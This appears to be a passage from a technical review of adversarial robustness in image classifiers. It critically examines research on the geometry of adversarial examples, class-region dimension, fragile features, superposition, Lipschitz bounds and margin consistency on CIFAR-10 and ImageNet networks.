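Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculate how large the sample must be. They model the natural images of each class as a smooth surface and ask for correct labels not only on the surfaces but everywhere within ε of them. They call this thickened region a tube. As before, let 2r be the smallest distance between two classes, and suppose that every possible picture of a class has a training picture of that class within a distance c. A perturbed picture is then at most ε + c from a training picture of its own class and at least 2r − ε from any other class. The nearest neighbour therefore gives the right label if

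c < 2(r − ε).

For CIFAR-10, taking r from the training pictures and ε = 8/255, c would have to be below 0.15. Measurements by Yang and colleagues and Park and colleagues together show that the real data are far from meeting this condition. No test picture lies within 0.22 of a training picture of another class. A nearest-neighbour rule mislabels 82% of test pictures, and these are even further from their own class, so their closest training picture of the right class is more than 0.22 away.

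The number of pictures needed to fill such gaps grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface, though not with the number of pixels. Voting among more neighbours doesn't easily solve the problem either. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite a result by Yizhen Wang, Somesh Jha and Kamalika Chaudhuri for the harder case where labels are partly random. In that case, a vote among k neighbours is robust if k is of the order of √(d n log n), for n training pictures with d values each. If we ignore the constant factor, that is about 41,000 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, and a vote among so many could hardly tell the classes apart.

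### Directions off the data manifold

Well-separated classes don't prevent a learned function from being fragile, because training data constrain it only where there are data. Suppose that each input has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10. Pictures of class A have −1 as their first value, pictures of class B have +1, and all the other values are zero. The classes are 2 apart, so r is about 32 times a budget of 8/255. A linear classifier with a weight of 1 on the first value and a weight of c on each of the others labels every picture correctly, whatever c is. But an attacker who lowers all the values of a B picture by ε reduces its score from 1 to

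1 − ε(1 + 3,071c),

which is negative as soon as c is slightly more than 0.01. The data contain no evidence against such weights, because on every training picture they multiply zeros. Training on the loss alone would leave them at whatever values they started with.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make this argument for curved surfaces. If a class lies on an m-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space, then d − m directions lead away from the surface, a number they call the codimension. A classifier can label the whole surface correctly and still be wrong just beside it, and a higher codimension gives an attacker more directions to search. They regard high codimension as a key reason adversarial examples are so common. The argument holds even if the classes don't overlap and the classifier makes no mistakes on natural images.

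One would hope that adversarial training fills in the missing directions, since it trains on a small ball of perturbed inputs around each picture. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that these balls cover very little of the tube. For n training pictures, straight-line distance and a surface of m-dimensional volume V, the share covered is at most roughly

n · (2π / (d − m))^(m/2) · ε^m / V.

If a flat ten-dimensional patch in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional space is only ε wide in each direction, 50,000 balls of radius ε centred on it would still cover less than two billionths of its tube (the points within ε of the patch). Almost all of the tube lies nearly ε away from the patch, so a point there is inside a ball only if the ball's centre is very near the spot on the patch closest to that point.

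They also compare the two methods on a pair of parallel flat classes. A learner that guarantees correct labels only inside the balls needs at least 2^(m/2) times as many training pictures as a nearest-neighbour rule, or about a thousand times as many for m = 20. This comparison is unfavourable to adversarial training because it assumes that the learner may label points outside the balls arbitrarily. Real networks generalise beyond the balls to some extent, since they have some robust accuracy on test pictures. The proof still explains how a network can resist attacks on 93% of its training pictures but on fewer than half of new ones.

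The best boundary also depends on the attacker's norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two classes that form concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best boundary against L2 attacks lies halfway between the spheres, 0.15 from each. The best boundary against L∞ attacks comes within about 0.03 of the inner sphere in L2 distance. A network that learned this L∞ boundary would therefore be vulnerable to small L2 attacks, even though nothing went wrong in training.

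### How vulnerability grows with the budget

Separation is a single worst-case distance, and it doesn't determine how many images are vulnerable in a given network. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, instead considers the input margin φ(x) of each natural image x and the share of the data with φ(x) ≤ ε. Among correctly labelled images, this is the share that an ideal attack with budget ε could bring to the boundary. If the classes are r-separated, this share is zero at every budget below r for the classifier in the existence proof, but for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it rises to nearly 100% at budgets well below r.

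The theory describes how fast the share rises. When the budget grows from ε to ε + t, for small t, the newly vulnerable share in one region of the data is proportional to t^γ, up to constant factors, with

γ = (m − d₀) / β.

Here m is the dimension of the data manifold, d₀ is the number of directions along it in which φ stays level to first order, and β is the power with which φ rises in the remaining directions. In the ordinary case φ rises linearly in one direction, so γ = 1 and doubling t doubles the newly vulnerable share. If φ rises quadratically in that direction, γ = ½ and vulnerability sets in abruptly. If the vulnerable region grows from a single point of a ten-dimensional manifold and φ rises linearly in every direction, γ = 10 and doubling t multiplies the share by about a thousand. Two networks with the same smallest margin can therefore have very different robust accuracy at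 a budget slightly above that margin.

Huang also distinguishes whether a vulnerable region exists from whether a particular attack can reach it. An attack follows a local signal such as the gradient, and it may fail when that signal points away from the nearest boundary. This describes gradient masking geometrically, as a case where the measured share of vulnerable pictures is too low although φ hasn't changed. The growth law assumes that φ behaves regularly in each region. Huang presents the theory as a structural account and leaves computation and statistical estimation to studies of concrete problems. Applying the theory to CIFAR-10 would require estimates of m, d₀ and β, as well as the input margins.

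## Why is almost every image close to a region the network assigns to another class?

Photographs of different classes lie well apart in pixel space, but the region a network assigns to a class contains much more than photographs. Salvatore and colleagues propose that each class's confident region spreads through nearly all of image space. An attacker could then start from any picture and reach some part of the "dog" region, for example, with a small change. They support this with measurements of the regions' dimensions and their distances from images, but the two kinds of measurement are less independent than they seem.

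### Sampling a region from noise

Salvatore and colleagues sample the confident region of each class c, meaning the images x that a network assigns to c with a probability p(c | x) above 0.9, because they can't list every image in it. They start each sample from pure noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then repeatedly step along the gradient of log p(c | x) with respect to the pixels, clipping any value that leaves the permitted range after each step, until the probability passes 0.9. In effect, this is a targeted attack that starts from noise and has no limit on how much it can change the image. For CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million samples per class.

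They estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud in two ways. For images with D values each, the participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D along the cloud's principal axes:

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j².

The ratio is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, and 3,072 if all 3,072 directions have equal variance.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a surface with d dimensions, the share of samples for which r₂/r₁ is at most μ is 1 − μ^(−d). Fitting this curve to the observed ratios gives d. Half the samples have a ratio below 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.0014 for d = 500. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, and for the confident regions it was still rising at a million samples. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat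 it as a lower bound.

They applied both estimates to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so they defined its region for a caption as all images whose representation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the caption's. For an ordinary ImageNet network, they used only the participation ratio, with a threshold of 0.8.

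| Network and images | Values per image | Participation ratio, natural / region | Two-neighbour estimate, natural / region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 / about 3,060 | about 20 / at least 500 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 10 / 2,650 | 21 / at least 412 |
| Ordinary network, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 / over 130,000 | – |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 / over 135,000 | about 45 / at least 3,450 |

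As a control, one of the captions given to CLIP was the gibberish string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its region had practically the same dimension as those of the meaningful captions, and the samples for all the captions looked like noise. High dimension is therefore not limited to networks trained on fixed labels, but the gibberish result also suggests that the estimate depends little on the concept in the caption. Ordinary photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple matching caption, hardly more than the 0.25 of white noise. Because the regions were defined by a similarity threshold of 0.6, CLIP's "bedroom" region excludes typical photographs of bedrooms.

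### The trend across 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The participation ratio, averaged over the ten classes, fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The two-neighbour estimate fell to about 150, still well above the value of about 24 for natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio also fell as robust accuracy rose.

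Single classes vary widely around these averages, and samples from the regions with the lowest ratios begin to look like the class:

| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Look like noise |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable for these two classes |
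| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable for these three classes |

The second network fits the hypothesis poorly. Its frog region has nearly as high a ratio as the ordinary network's regions, yet the network resists attacks on 43% of test pictures, which is more than half the current record. A network can evidently have a ratio close to the maximum and still be quite robust.

The squared straight-line distance from the starting noise to the sample followed the opposite trend, from close to zero for the regions with the highest ratios to about 600 for those with the lowest. The average squared distance between two random noise images is 3,072/6 = 512. For adversarial examples, the relevant distance is from real pictures, so Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement for the truck region, starting from natural images of other classes. These distances were slightly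 shorter than those from noise, and the two sets were strongly correlated across networks.

### The ellipsoid model

To explain why dimension and distance might be linked, Salvatore and colleagues model the confident region as a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid in the D-dimensional space of images. The ellipsoid is centred at a random point in the cube of permitted values, and they ask how far a random image lies from it.

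Each coordinate of the line from the centre to the image is the difference of two uniform random numbers, so its variance is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, the image must cover the whole difference, which contributes (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre and needs to cover only the part of that length outside the ellipsoid. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes, treating it as a sphere of radius R gives

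expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

For a 20-dimensional ellipsoid in CIFAR-10's space, the formula gives a squared distance of about 509. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the first term vanishes and the distance depends on R. Salvatore and colleagues drew the half-axes uniformly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. Since √(3,072/6) is about 22.6, the formula gives a squared distance of (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, but they report about 50.

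The larger figure is right for the ellipsoid, and the gap comes from treating it as a sphere. A random image sticks out mainly along the short axes, which the average radius hides. If y_i is the image's coordinate along an axis of half-length r_i, the nearest point of the ellipsoid has the coordinate

y_i · r_i² / (r_i² + λ),

where λ takes the value that puts the point on the surface. Solving this numerically gives λ ≈ 86 and a squared distance of about 52. An axis of half-length 6 contributes about 65 times as much to this total as one of half-length 30.

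Both figures are too large to explain attacks at the usual budget, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only about 3. The model therefore supports the direction of the trend but not its size. It also predicts little further gain for networks that are already robust, because lowering the dimension from 250 to 10 raises the squared distance only from about 470 to 510, a 4% increase in straight-line distance.

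A high dimension doesn't guarantee closeness either. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions and the highest possible participation ratio, but its squared distance from a typical random image is about (22.6 − 1)², or 467. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone can't determine the distance. In their model, the ellipsoid comes close because it is also very wide.

### What the dimension estimates measure

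Strictly speaking, every non-empty confident region in CIFAR-10's space has 3,072 dimensions, even in the most robust network. The probability changes continuously with the pixels, so any image inside the region is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also inside it. The estimates describe the shape of the sampled cloud, which depends on the sampling method.

For the ordinary network, the samples barely moved, so the cloud is almost the same as the noise it started from. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or about 3,063, so the reported 3,060 adds little to the finding that the distances are short. Part of the correlation between high dimension and short distance comes from the method itself, because samples that barely move keep the dimension of noise.

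A low participation ratio can also mislead. A cloud with the variance of uniform noise, 1/12, in 3,000 directions and a variance of 10 in ten more has a participation ratio of 350²/1,021, or about 120, although its variance is at least that of uniform noise in all 3,010 directions. The robust networks may be partly like this. Salvatore and colleagues found that their variances cover a wider range than the ordinary network's, but without the long tail of nearly zero variances that natural images have.

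The 0.9 threshold also complicates the comparison. Halving all of a network's scores before the softmax would leave every predicted label and the true robust accuracy unchanged, but it would lower the highest probabilities and shrink the 0.9 region. Robust networks' confidence on natural pictures is usually well below 0.9, so their samples must reach much higher confidence than natural pictures do, while an ordinary network's samples need not. Setting each network's threshold relative to its confidence on natural pictures would show how much of the trend comes from this difference.

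The distances are upper bounds, since the search stops at the first suitable image and a nearer one may exist. For some networks, mostly the more robust ones, Salvatore and colleagues had to add noise or momentum to the search. If this made the paths less direct, the distances for those networks would be overestimated. The search also failed for two network-class pairs, including the horse region of the top network on the leaderboard.

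Even with perfect measurements, the trend across networks would only be a correlation, because none of the 18 training methods was designed to reduce the dimension. A more direct test would be to reduce the dimension without adversarial training and then attack the network.

### The opposite result from 2022

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) found that more robust networks have higher-dimensional class regions. Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli worked on both that paper and the 2026 paper.

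The 2022 method searches random slices of image space. Each slice contains the images reachable from X₀, a training picture of another class, by moving along d random directions. In three dimensions, a plane and a line generally meet because their dimensions add up to at least 3, while two lines generally miss each other. By the same reasoning, if a slice needs d* dimensions before the search reaches a 50% probability for the class, the class region has about D − d* dimensions, where D is the dimension of image space. For an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, all ten regions had dimensions above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any class.

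Confident regions aren't flat, so Fort and colleagues use a theorem about random slices to extend this count to other shapes. The result then depends on how much of the view from X₀ a region takes up, so it can be higher because the region is wider or closer.

The two papers differ in almost every part of the comparison:

| | Fort and colleagues | Salvatore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks compared | Ordinary training, 11 widths | RobustBench networks, mostly trained to resist attacks |
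| Robustness | To Gaussian noise and 15 common kinds of image damage | To AutoAttack at 8/255 |
| Probability threshold | 50% | 90% |
| Dimension | D minus the size of the smallest successful slice | Spread of samples that start from noise |

Both results can therefore be true. A network may be robust to random noise and still fail under nearly every attack, as Su and colleagues' collapsed networks did. Among ordinary networks, Fort and colleagues found that larger training sets and wider layers, which improve accuracy, also raised the dimension. Averaging the predictions of several networks also improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. Neither paper applied both definitions to the same networks. Running the slice method on adversarially trained networks would show whether the disagreement comes from the definition or from the kind of robustness.

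The papers also disagree about the participation ratio of natural images. Fort and colleagues give 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, while the later paper gives about 10. A value of 260 would mean that the most robust networks already match natural images, but it can't be a participation ratio in the usual sense. Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 principal components account for 90% of a class's variance, which limits the ratio to at most 98/0.9², or about 121.

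### Predictive but fragile features

Measuring the distance to the "dog" region doesn't explain why a particular change to a cat picture leads there. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the change adds patterns that really do predict "dog". For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. The feature is fragile if an attacker can make that average negative:

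average of [ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] < 0.

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, fragile or not, so the network learns both kinds.

To test this, they attacked each CIFAR-10 training picture until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the picture as that class. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still labelled 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. In a harder version, all pictures from the same original class got the same wrong label, so what a person could see in them consistently matched the wrong label. A network trained on these pictures labelled 43.7% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

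The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also applies to real pictures. If the region had just happened to lie nearby in an arbitrary direction, the second network would have learned nothing about real dogs from them. But Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes, and cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran from which a network can't learn to classify normal pictures.

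Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for the directions in pixel space along which a network's decision boundaries curve most. On CIFAR-10, one of these directions was a faint diamond-shaped striping, and adding enough of it made the network classify pictures of other classes as "frog", largely regardless of what else was in the picture. A few such directions could put almost every image close to another class's region, even if that region isn't spread evenly through pixel space. The paper also found that networks use these same directions to classify unaltered pictures, so suppressing them lowers accuracy.

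Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features wouldn't explain why the whole confident region contracts in robust networks. This objection isn't decisive, because the region's participation ratio can fall while the region still spreads in thousands of directions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether fragile features are useful in general. They built one set of CIFAR-10 pictures containing only fragile features and another containing only robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways, three of which used no labels, and tested how well a linear classifier could use the resulting representations. In the worst of the four cases, the robust features gave 79% of the accuracy obtained from ordinary pictures, and the fragile ones only 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one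 way of learning. This conclusion matters less for ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels and can be fooled through a shortcut as easily as through a more general feature. The comparison may also be biased towards this result, because Li and colleagues extracted both kinds of feature with networks trained on labels.

### Interference between stored features

A more recent account looks at how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, of length 1, reading out feature j gives

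v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small for natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Spreading a change of total length ρ evenly over them moves the target's readout by ρ × 0.1 × √100 = ρ, as much as applying the whole change to the target itself.

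Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were active less often, the networks stored more of them and were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the overlap between features. In ResNet-18 they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and only indirectly. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a small number of features, and it did so more accurately for robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition, though activations that are simpler for another reason could also be easier to rewrite. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

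Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predict the attack itself. In a linear network with encoder W_e, the best L2 perturbation for changing class j to class k is proportional to

W_eᵀ (w_k − w_j).

When the network had to fit six classes into two dimensions, PGD's perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction. In 1,000 attempts, PGD found no adversarial examples when every class had its own dimension.

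The evidence that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability is weaker for image classifiers with enough dimensions for their classes. Stevinson and colleagues measured how each attack on a CIFAR-10 network changed the scores of the classes it wasn't aimed at, and compared these changes with the overlaps between the head's weight vectors. The correlation was 0.89 when the last representation had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the last representation usually has hundreds of dimensions, yet the networks are still easy to fool, so overlap between the class vectors is unlikely to be the main cause. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, can reduce the representation's effective dimensions and bring the correlation back up to 0.79. Overlapping features in earlier layers might also matter, but the main experiments covered only the head.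 Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

The accounts based on fragile features and on superposition may describe the same process. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained the same kind of small network on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, which left fewer features to overlap. The set-up made this outcome likely, however, because a weak feature never exceeded 0.2 and the attack could make a change of length about 1, enough to swamp any of them. In real images, a fragile feature needn't be faint, and nobody can list the features in advance to check which ones a robust network has dropped.

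## Does distance in a hidden layer predict how large a perturbation an input can withstand?

Finding an input margin, the smallest change that alters the prediction, requires a search through pixel space. The feature margin needs only one pass through the network. Because the linear head's boundaries are flat, the straight-line distance from a representation to the boundary between the predicted class i and another class j is

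(z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖,

where z are the scores and w the head's weight vectors. The feature margin is the smallest of these distances over all j. If it predicted the input margin, one could pick out the vulnerable pictures without attacking any of them. Whether it does depends on how much the layers below the head stretch distances.

### From the feature margin back to the pixels

Suppose that the layers up to the representation φ stretch every distance by at most a factor of L:

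‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

A perturbation δ then moves the representation by at most L‖δ‖. If the picture x has feature margin m, its representation must move at least m to reach a boundary, so the prediction can't change as long as

‖δ‖ < m / L.

With a feature margin of m = 10, this guarantees safety against any change of length below 0.1 if L = 100, and below 5 if L = 2. Without a bound on L, the feature margin guarantees nothing. An L∞ attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean length of up to √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. For the guarantee to cover every such attack with m = 10, L must be below about 5.7.

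Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) applied the same relation to the network's final scores in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The logit margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If L now covers the whole network, including the head, the guaranteed radius is the logit margin divided by √2 · L. The √2 is needed because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the length of the change in the score vector. The guarantee is only that the prediction won't change within this radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network that is confidently wrong about a picture therefore stays wrong throughout the radius.

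A simple network shows how little a large margin means when L is unknown. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, consider one with two classes, where the second score is always zero and the first is

A − n · t,

with t the distance moved from the picture in one particular direction. The logit margin at the picture is A, and the slope is n. They use this to prove that the margin and the slope can both be as large as one likes. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the network gives its answer a probability of 99.995%, yet the boundary is only 0.01 away. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. The usual loss functions reward a large logit margin, which, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) notes, doesn't necessarily increase the input margin.

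### Multiplying the features by ten

Multiplying a network's last hidden representation by ten and dividing the head's weight vectors by ten changes no prediction or input margin, just as doubling the representations of a collapsed network made no attack harder. But it multiplies the feature margin by ten, because the numerator in the formula stays the same while the denominator shrinks to a tenth. L also grows tenfold, so m/L doesn't change. A network with ten times the feature margins of another may therefore be just as easy to fool, so raw feature distances can't be compared across networks.

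This change does not affect the logit margin, but the logit margin grows or shrinks with the overall scale of the scores. That scale differs between training methods and has no effect on labels or input margins. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) looked for the logit margin below which 95% of a network's vulnerable pictures lie, counting a picture as vulnerable if an attack of at most 8/255 changes its label. This threshold ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across their robust CIFAR-10 networks, so a logit margin of 5 is well above the threshold in one network and well below it in another.

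### The stretching factor of a real network

Dividing by L would solve the problem of scale, but computing L exactly is intractable for large networks. An upper bound is easier to compute, by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. For a linear layer, this factor is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. The product is a valid upper bound, but it assumes the worst case, in which the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most.

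Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how loose this bound is. Their lower bound on L was the network's steepest slope at any of the images they sampled. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the upper and lower bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Even before training, the upper bound was around 10²⁷, so a logit margin of 10 would give a guaranteed radius of less than 10⁻²⁶.

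The true factor is probably much closer to the lower bound. In a two-dimensional example, Khromov and Singh sampled the whole space densely and got 144.2, compared with a lower bound of 135.8 and an upper bound of 389.1. But a lower bound can't support a guarantee, because the network may be steeper at a point nobody sampled. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the same reason for not basing guarantees on estimates of the slope around a single picture.

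In principle, it would be enough to bound the network's stretching factor only near the picture. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves that the ratio of the logit margin to this local stretching factor controls the radius of perturbation a picture can withstand. Its training method enlarges the margin and penalises changes in the network's probabilities when a picture is randomly perturbed. This penalty reduces average sensitivity, but the theorem depends on the worst-case sensitivity, which is what an attacker looks for.

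The other option is to build the network so that L is small. If no layer can stretch any distance, L is at most 1 for the whole network, and the logit margin gives a useful guarantee after one pass. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, these networks improved the share of pictures with a correct label guaranteed against perturbations of length 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind. That share is a lower bound on robust accuracy, unlike accuracy measured with attacks.

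### Ranking pictures without a guarantee

Most robust networks have no useful bound on L, but ranking pictures from most to least vulnerable doesn't require one. The layers only need to stretch distances by about the same factor around every picture, however large that factor is.

An upper bound on the stretching, even a tight one, doesn't ensure that logit margins rank inputs by how large a perturbation they can withstand. Suppose a network's logit margin can change by at most 1 per unit of input distance. One picture has an input margin of 1 and a logit margin of 0.9, and another has an input margin of 2 and a logit margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the bound, but the logit margins rank the pictures in the wrong order because the logit margin changes much more slowly with distance around the second picture.

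An upper limit on the input margin requires a further assumption. Suppose that every picture has a straight path to the boundary along which the margin falls by at least ℓ per unit of distance. The input margin then lies between m/L and m/ℓ. If L is three times ℓ, a picture whose margin is more than three times another's must have the larger input margin, but if their margins are similar, either picture could have the larger input margin. In the ideal case, L equals ℓ and the margin is proportional to the distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to come close to this, with scores equal to the distance itself.

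Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins put all inputs in the same order as its input margins. In symbols, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂),

where d_in is the input margin and d_out the logit margin. They use the logit margin because it is proportional to the feature margin when the head's weight vectors are all equally far apart. This is roughly true in practice. When they used the exact feature margin instead, the correlations reported below changed by at most 0.04.

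They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget ε, some threshold λ on the logit margin perfectly separates the vulnerable inputs from the others. To show that consistency implies separation, let λ be the logit margin of the vulnerable input with the largest input margin. Every other vulnerable input has an input margin at most as large, so by consistency its logit margin is at most λ. Every input that is not vulnerable has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ.

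For the other direction, suppose x₁ has a larger input margin than x₂ but not a larger logit margin. Set ε equal to the input margin of x₂. Then x₂ is vulnerable and x₁ isn't, but any logit-margin threshold high enough to flag x₂ also flags x₁. The proof doesn't cover exact ties between input margins. The theorem is close to a restatement of the definition, and it doesn't show that any real network is margin-consistent.

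### Measurements on 32 robust networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, nearly all trained to resist L∞ attacks and most taken from RobustBench. They estimated the input margin of each of the 10,000 test images with FAB, an AutoAttack attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. They set no limit on the size of the change, so that FAB could reach the boundary from every image.

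They compared the two orders using Kendall's rank correlation, which considers every pair of pictures:

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in opposite orders).

A τ of 1 means the orders agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so τ = 0.75 means the logit margin orders 87.5% of pairs correctly.

The correlation ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.28 to 0.82 on CIFAR-10. All but two of the CIFAR-10 networks reached at least 0.68. It was similar for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 attacks (0.66 to 0.80) and for five ImageNet networks, each tested on 1,000 pictures (0.63 to 0.78). So in most robust networks, the logit margin predicts well, though far from perfectly, which pictures are vulnerable.

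The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. The last column gives the share of non-vulnerable pictures wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable ones.

| CIFAR-10 network | Robust accuracy | Rank correlation | Flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, trained to enlarge input margins | 41.44% | 0.28 | 82.56% |
| WideResNet-28-10, trained to enlarge input margins | 63.89% | 0.43 | 83.42% |
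| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 36.91% | 0.75 | 23.23% |
| WideResNet-28-10, the most robust of the 19 | 67.73% | 0.73 | 17.90% |
| ResNet-18, the most consistent of the 19 | 51.06% | 0.82 | 13.26% |

The third most robust of the 19 networks (63.89% robust accuracy) had the second-lowest correlation, while the least robust (36.91%) had a correlation of 0.75. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy. There is no reason to expect that it would, because halving all of a network's input margins would make it much easier to fool but leave the order of the pictures, and therefore τ, unchanged. So the logit margin can rank the pictures within a network without showing which of two networks is more robust.

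The logit margin can still help estimate a network's robust accuracy if a few attacks are used to set a threshold. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen test images and found the margin that best separated the vulnerable ones from the rest. They then counted how many of all 10,000 test images the network classified correctly with a margin above that threshold. This estimate was close to the published robust accuracy for the networks with high correlations, but not for the two exceptions.

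Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the two orders agree because, around each picture, the layers below the head multiply distances by a roughly constant factor, at least in the direction of the boundary. In support, they found that the distance between the representations of a picture and its nearest adversarial example correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. A constant factor would produce these correlations, but they don't show how constant the factor is.

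### The exceptions and a learned margin

The two networks with low correlations were both trained with methods that Ngnawé and colleagues list among those that try to maximise the input margin itself. Moving the boundary directly might weaken its link to the scores at the unaltered picture. But two networks are little evidence, and a network of the same size trained with the first of these methods against L2 attacks had a correlation of 0.66. That was the lowest of the ten L2 networks but much higher than 0.28.

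For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network, with five layers of 512 units, to predict the input margin from the last hidden representation. They attacked 5,000 training pictures to estimate their input margins, kept 1,000 for validation, and trained the small network to minimise the squared error of its predictions. They call its output a pseudo-margin.

| Network | Correlation, logit margin / pseudo-margin | Flagged by mistake, logit margin / pseudo-margin |
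|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 0.28 / 0.57 | 82.56% / 51.13% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.43 / 0.62 | 83.42% / 33.00% |

The improvement means the representations contained information about the input margin that the distance to the head's flat boundary did not capture. But the correlations remained below those of the other 17 networks. Computing the pseudo-margin also requires thousands of attacks and new training for every network, and any errors in the attack carry over to it.

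Later work has applied margin consistency more than it has tested it. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours, giving slides with small logit margins more weight in training. It reports Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation between the feature space and the logits. Both come from the same head, so a high correlation between them doesn't show that either predicts the input margin.

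Asante and colleagues tested a different use of the margin: choosing which images to attack during adversarial training. To reduce the computation needed, they attacked only 20% of the images in each batch and compared ways of choosing them. On CIFAR-10, choosing by logit margin gave 31.92% accuracy under 50-step PGD, no better than choosing at random (31.95%). Choosing the images whose scores changed most when the image was flipped, shifted or partly erased gave 38.49%. On CIFAR-100, choosing by logit margin was better than choosing at random (12.83% versus 10.22%).

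This is compatible with the high rank correlations, because the most vulnerable pictures aren't necessarily the most useful ones to train on, and a network partway through training may not yet be margin-consistent. Flips and erasures also change a picture far more than an attack of 8/255 can, so the better-performing score doesn't estimate the input margin either.

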